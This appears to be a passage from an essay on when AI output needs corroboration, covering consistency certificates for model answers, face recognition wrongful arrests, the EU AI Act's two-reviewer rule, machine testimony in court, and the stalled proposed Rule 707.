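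Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model might never change its answers and so get Strong Warrant for everything, including its mistakes. The certificate also covers only a limited number of variations, so it may miss a question that would have reversed the model's answer. When they asked whether an electric car or a train uses less energy per person, two of Anthropic's models earned Strong Warrant, while people split 12 to 10. The certificate cannot show whether the models were more accurate than the people or merely consistent.

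The certificate's idea of warrant comes partly from philosophical work on safety, in which a belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. But without a known answer, the certificate can test only whether the recommendation could easily have been different, so a model that consistently repeats a myth would pass.

Behavioural tests can still change how much weight a user should give a model's statement. If recommendations that pass are right more often than those that fail, passing makes a recommendation more likely to be right. In terms of the rare-disorder example, the tests help a user estimate the likelihood ratio of the model's report, but they do not provide a second ratio to multiply by. To find out how much weight a pass deserves, somebody has to compare the test results with answers established in another way. In the 40-question study, experts supplied those answers.

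### What still calls for human judgement

Experts might therefore be needed less to confirm individual answers than to decide what deserves checking and what the result means, since a kernel can confirm theorems without showing which ones matter. Seven mathematicians make a similar case in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026). They are optimistic about AI but alarmed by calls to formalise everything as fast as possible, because they think doing so is more likely to cause lasting damage than merely to waste resources.

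There is also reason to consult people even if they are no more accurate than machines. Whether Mathlib's definition captures the Riemann hypothesis depends on what mathematicians mean by it. A model could learn this from their papers, perhaps very well, but if it disagreed with all of them about what they meant, it would be wrong. Similarly, if a hospital wants a program to flag "urgent" cases, its staff have to decide what they count as urgent before anyone can write a test.

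The case for relying on experts is weaker when they interpret a result. Suppose the patient's thyroid-stimulating hormone is slightly high but her thyroxine is normal. The laboratory can confirm both figures, but not whether they explain her tiredness. Her doctor may notice that she recently had a baby or sleeps badly, which the patient never thought to tell the model. A model with this information might interpret the figures equally well, so the case for relying on the doctor rests on what she can find out and how often she is right, not on her being human.

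The patient must then decide whether a small chance of feeling better is worth years of tablets and regular blood tests. Vardi and Sedoc note that the same certificate may be enough for a low-stakes, reversible decision but not for one that is hard to undo. Her doctor can tell her how often the tablets help and how easily she could stop taking them, but can't know from training in endocrinology how much she minds taking a tablet every morning.

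## Corroboration rules in courts and regulation

When police or courts rely on a wrong answer, other people bear most of the consequences, whereas a patient who relies on a wrong diagnosis bears most of them herself. Several institutions have therefore made corroboration compulsory, although some of their rules require a second source and others only require a second person to sign off.

### Face recognition as a lead

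A face recognition program converts a photograph of an unknown person into a set of numbers, then lists the faces in a database whose numbers are most similar. It can produce such a list even if the person is not in the database. Many police forces therefore treat a match as an investigative lead, which justifies investigating someone but not arresting them.

In 2018 somebody stole watches from a shop in Detroit. A face recognition program picked out Robert Williams's driving licence photograph as a likely match for a man on the shop's security video. Police included his picture in a photo lineup, and a security contractor who had watched the video but had not seen the theft chose him. In January 2020 officers arrested Williams, who was not the thief, outside his home and held him for about 30 hours. He sued, alleging that the detective had misled the magistrate by omitting information from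 the warrant application. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the city had no policy on face recognition when police used it in his case. Detroit later agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its rules, as White (2024) reports in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*.

The contractor gave the police a nominal second source against Williams. She had only compared his picture with the same video the program had used, so her identification had no better basis than the program's.

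Even a real eyewitness adds less than one might expect. Suppose a match makes it 20 per cent likely that a suspect is guilty, which is odds of 1 to 4. An eyewitness picks the culprit from a lineup 70 per cent of the time if he is in it, and picks a particular innocent man 10 per cent of the time. Her choice would then have a likelihood ratio of 7 and raise the probability to about 64 per cent. But the program selected this suspect because he looks like the culprit. If she would pick an innocent lookalike 50 per cent of the time, her choice raises the probability to only about 26 per cent:

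1/4 × 0.70/0.50 = 0.35

The ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* calls such a lineup "rigged" and blames the procedure for every wrongful arrest in Detroit that involved facial recognition.

The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) includes the settlement and a new police directive as attachments. The directive contains two very different checks. An examiner who finds a lead must "corroborate" it with at least one other examiner and a supervisor, and all three must sign off. Before an arrest, officers also need "additional independent reliable evidence", such as phone location data, DNA or a timeline of the suspect's movements. A match combined with a lineup identification is not enough for an arrest.

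Only the requirement for additional evidence guarantees corroboration. Three people who compare the same two photographs may catch a careless match, but a strong resemblance could mislead them all. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) quotes a Detroit police statement that the policy already adopted after the Williams case included "three independent sign offs". Metro Times reports that wrongful arrests continued even under rules that treated a match only as a tip. In 2023 police arrested Porcha Woodruff, then eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after a face recognition match and a lineup in which the victim picked her.

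Other parts of the settlement deal with how the check works in practice:

- Officers may not hold a lineup on the strength of a match alone, tell the witness that face recognition produced the lead, or use a photograph from the search in the lineup.
- Every lead report must list the features of the probe image that make the result less reliable, such as poor light or a partly hidden face. It must also warn that any result is false if the suspect's photograph isn't in the database.
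- The police must audit arrests and warrants that followed a face recognition lead, going back to 2017, and tell the prosecutor about any that lacked independent evidence.
- Officers may run searches only for certain violent crimes and for first-degree home invasion.

Under the last of these rules, a shoplifting case like the one against Williams would not qualify for a search at all.

A federal judge in Kentucky has since stated a similar requirement as a matter of constitutional law. Alain Vizcay Osorio went to jail on suspicion of cheque fraud after a face recognition match, and prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 the judge refused to dismiss his lawsuit against the detective. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests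 based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The lawsuit alleges that local policy already treated matches as leads and that the detective failed to investigate further. No court has yet ruled on those allegations.

These rules support the demand for corroboration, but not the claim that experts must provide it. In Osorio's case, evidence of where he was on the day did more to clear him than a specialist's comparison of the two faces could have.

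### Two people for one match

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems for remote biometric identification, which identify people from their faces or other bodily features, usually at a distance and without their active involvement. Under Article 14(5), the organisation using such a system may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

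The article does not apply to systems that only confirm that someone is who he claims to be, such as a gate that compares a traveller's face with his passport. It also allows an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. A country could therefore exempt the searches most likely to lead to an arrest. Another rule in the Act still prevents police from basing a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the output of a search through recorded images, but it doesn't specify what else they need.

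How much Article 14(5) adds depends on what "separately" means in practice. Reviewers who compare the same two photographs will tend to be fooled by the same lookalikes, even if they work apart. A reviewer who checked where the person was at the time would be a much better second source, but the article does not require this. One of the Act's explanatory recitals also allows the person operating the system to be one of the two reviewers, and accepts automatic logs as a record of their checks.

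Article 14(5) requires each reviewer to verify the match rather than just sign off on it, but it doesn't require independent evidence. This might work well for catching obvious errors, such as a match between two people of very different ages, but badly for catching false matches between people who look alike, which are the errors a good face recognition program is most likely to make.

The rule is not yet in force. Gibson Dunn's *EU AI Act Omnibus Agreement* gives 2 August 2026 as the original application date for this group of high-risk systems. In June 2026, EU lawmakers adopted amendments that postponed the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Biometric Update's *EU pushes AI Act deadlines for high-risk systems, including biometrics* confirms that the delay covers systems that rely on biometrics.

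### What cross-examination can find

Courts have long tested witnesses by putting them under oath and letting the other side question them. The hearsay rule generally stops a witness from repeating what someone else said outside court as proof that it is true, because the other side cannot question the absent speaker.

In *Machine Testimony*, Roth (2017) asks what should replace this test when the source is a machine. One of her examples is Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado, whom border agents arrested in 2003 for re-entering the United States illegally. He said he had still been in Mexico. An officer testified that she had taken a satellite reading and entered the coordinates into Google Earth, which placed a marker on the American side of the border. The appeal court agreed that the marker would have been hearsay if a person had placed it by hand, but treated it much like physical evidence because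 a program had placed it.

Lizarraga-Tirado's lawyer could ask the officer whether she had typed the coordinates correctly. But questioning her could not have revealed an error in the satellite reading, because she had no way of knowing about one.

Lawyers traditionally worry that an absent speaker may have been insincere, ambiguous, forgetful or mistaken about what she saw. Roth argues that machines have related "black box dangers". A machine may produce a falsehood because of how people programmed or trained it, give imprecise output, or analyse an event wrongly because of an error in its design, inputs or operation. But a machine has no character for dishonesty, and Roth thinks the hearsay rule would be hard to adapt to machines because it is built around the oath, physical confrontation and cross-examination. An oath makes a witness afraid to lie, and questioning may catch her contradicting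 herself, but neither helps when a program is wrong because its training data were unrepresentative.

Roth also warns that calling a human expert may not help. Like a doctor who endorses a diagnosis she hasn't checked, the expert can be a "mere scrivener" who repeats what a machine produced. The jury then sees the expert questioned while the machine goes largely unexamined.

Roth recommends safeguards suited to machine evidence rather than a general ban on it. They include testing software before anyone uses it in a case, letting the other side run it with different inputs, and disclosing its earlier outputs. She also proposes jury instructions and rules requiring corroboration.

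### When the expert has relied on AI

Two American cases show that experts do act as scriveners, and that questioning them can reveal it. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a dispute over a trust in a New York court, a financial expert had used Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, to check his damages calculations. He could not remember what he had typed or tell the court what sources Copilot had used or how it had reached its results.

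The judge himself asked Copilot, on three court computers, what $250,000 invested in a particular fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. The answers ranged from about $948,000 to just over $951,000. He held that the court could not accept an AI system's calculations without evidence that the system was reliable. He also held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they offer it, so that the court can hold a hearing on whether to admit it.

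The expert had used AI as the corroborating source, which reverses the usual order. The three answers differed by only about 0.3 per cent, which might not matter to an investor. But the question has a single right answer, which anyone could calculate in a spreadsheet from the fund's published returns. The expert instead chose a check that nobody could inspect.

*In re Celsius* (2023) arose from the bankruptcy of a cryptocurrency lender. A valuation expert submitted a 172-page report that an AI system had written on his instructions within 72 hours. He testified that people would have needed more than 1,000 hours to write a similar report. The judge excluded the AI-written report because the expert had not reviewed the source material himself, and because the report cited little support and contained errors, including repeated paragraphs.

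In both cases, the weakness came to light because the other side or the court could question a person. Cross-examination could show that there had been no meaningful human check, though it could not show what had gone wrong inside the program. This is a modest argument for having a human witness, even if Roth is right about machine error.

Other legal systems have begun with disclosure. A judge in England has instructed expert witnesses to be open about their use of AI (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*). *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) describes the Canadian province's draft rules for civil cases. Disclosure helps the other side know what to ask about, but it doesn't require anyone to have checked the AI's answer.

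### Proposed Rule 707

American federal courts already have a reliability test for expert witnesses, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. It would have applied to the Celsius expert's methods whether or not he had used AI. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes a harder case, a non-expert witness who "pressed the button" on a face recognition system and has no idea how it works. Rule 702 does not clearly apply to such a witness, so a party might avoid the test by not calling an expert.

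The committee that Furman chairs proposed Rule 707 to prevent this. Under its revised draft of May 2026, a party that offers the output of an AI system without an expert must show four things whenever Rule 702 would have applied to the same opinion from a witness:

1. The evidence will help the judge or jury.
2. It is based on sufficient facts or data.
3. It is the product of reliable principles and methods.
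4. It reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the facts of the case.

The committee's draft would "ordinarily" require the party to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, the court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate. Some commenters on an earlier draft wanted to require an expert every time. Others thought that unbiased tests could be enough, or that AI systems might one day validate themselves.

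This expert would have to show that the system is reliable and that somebody applied it properly to this case. She would not have to reach her own verdict on whose face is in the picture, as experts do in the argument for corroboration. In its draft explanatory note, the committee tells judges to consider whether the training data represent the people involved, whether the system has passed tests in similar circumstances, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have examined it. Rule 707 is therefore close to the weakest version of the argument's conclusion, in which experts test the system as a whole.

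Under the note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party has failed to prove its method reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and by proving, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. The committee thus treats a good test record as a possible substitute for an explanation, which is roughly what Durán and Formanek propose for scientists.

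An earlier draft covered all "machine-generated" evidence, though Steptoe's *AI in the Courtroom* notes that it exempted simple scientific instruments. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" too broad, and Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, made the same objection. The revised draft applies only to artificial intelligence, defined as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. That definition could still include some fairly simple programs.

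Critics also worried that the rule would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without an expert. Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. That seems right. Setting conditions for the practice may appear to approve of it, but the practice often has no clear conditions now.

Rule 707 is not in force, and its future is doubtful. On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to publish the revised draft for further comment until it had heard from technology experts. In June, the body above it sent the proposal back for further study, according to Proskauer. The committee then scheduled an October symposium to consider whether the rule was needed at all, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As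 Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that, even if revived, the rule could not take effect until more than three years after May 2026.

Another proposal, from the legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin, is to extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI systems and use the existing framework to decide which of them to admit (abstract in Solum, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026). He points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was guilty, although it would be hearsay if the officer repeated a neighbour's conclusion.

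That would certainly stop the officer, but the exceptions to the hearsay rule may not let in the right AI evidence. Roth objects that many of these exceptions rest on tradition and lack empirical support even when applied to people. For example, an excited remark at the scene of an accident may be admissible because courts have long thought that a shocked person has no time to invent a lie. No similar assumption would help a judge decide whether a face recognition match is accurate.

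### A human witness or access to the machine

The US Constitution gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. The Supreme Court has held that this right covers "testimonial" statements, which are roughly those that people make to provide evidence for a trial. It has treated forensic reports by human analysts as testimonial but has hinted that a machine's printout may be different.

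In *Human Confrontation*, Coleman (2026) argues that the right of confrontation should also apply to some machine statements. Suppose a police laboratory replaces its analysts with a fully automated system that compares DNA and a language model that writes the report. If the right did not cover the report because no person wrote it, the state could avoid cross-examination by automating. Coleman would bar the prosecution from using such a report unless it produced a live human witness.

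Coleman calls this person a "proximate witness" and suggests choosing one based on their involvement in the process, their knowledge of it, their responsibility for it, and how well they represent it. Someone who helped design the laboratory's robots and maintains them might qualify, as might someone the laboratory added to the process to review the report.

These two witnesses would provide different checks. A reviewer who repeated the comparison from the original sample could corroborate the result. An engineer who is responsible for the robots could explain how they work and admit to past faults, but might know nothing about this sample. If courts gave most weight to responsibility, they would get an endorsement rather than corroboration, and the defendant might be questioning one of Roth's scriveners.

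Coleman accepts that reliability is a main purpose of confrontation, but argues that dignity requires a human accuser. A person accused of a crime should be able to stand face to face with a human who acknowledges him and lets him take part in his own defence. Coleman thinks this would remain true even if machines became reliable, so disclosing a program's code could never be enough.

Other scholars would give defendants access to the system. Coleman cites a proposal by Benjamin Welton that includes disclosure of source code, wider discovery before trial and a chance for defendants to experiment with the system. If Williams had faced trial under such rules, his lawyers could have used the system to compare the shop's image with photographs of people known to have been elsewhere. If several of them had scored as high as he did, the jury would have learned that the match was weak evidence,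 which no witness could have told them without running the same test.

Companies may oppose access by claiming that their programs are trade secrets, and many defendants cannot afford an expert who knows how to test them. The code of an opaque system may reveal little, so being able to run the system is more useful than having a printout of its code. The subpostmasters in the Horizon cases would have needed a third kind of access, to the error logs.

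Access to the machine seems clearly better for finding errors than a witness who has only worked near it, but it doesn't serve the interest Coleman cares about most. Coleman mentions a "human-plus approach", under which the prosecution would have to produce both a person and the machine. The two requirements serve different purposes, so there is little reason apart from cost to make a defendant choose between them.

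### Fair procedure and reasonable belief

Courts refuse to act on many things that people reasonably believe, so even if they won't act on uncorroborated AI output, an individual may still be justified in believing it. If a neighbour tells a woman that he saw her son's stolen bicycle behind the library, she has good reason to believe him and go there. But a court would usually not let her repeat his remark as proof of where the bicycle was. The rule protects anyone who might be convicted on the neighbour's word without being able to question him.

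Legal rules also have to decide who bears the risk of an error. The state can imprison a defendant who had no say in which program the police used, so it is fair to make the state prove the program works. A patient who consults a language model about her thyroid has chosen the source, can stop using it, and can ask for a blood test before she acts. Even in the prison riot case, someone who thinks a court should acquit the accused man may still believe he is probably guilty.

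Some legal standards are still relevant to belief. One test is whether a rule would lose its purpose if the machine never made a mistake. The questions in the note to Rule 707 would, because they are about how often and in what circumstances a system goes wrong. The patient therefore has the same reason as a judge to ask whether anyone independent has tested the model on cases like hers. Coleman's requirement of a human witness would still have a purpose, since the defendant would still deserve to face a person. The patient has no accuser, so the lack of a person to confront is no reason for her to doubt the diagnosis.
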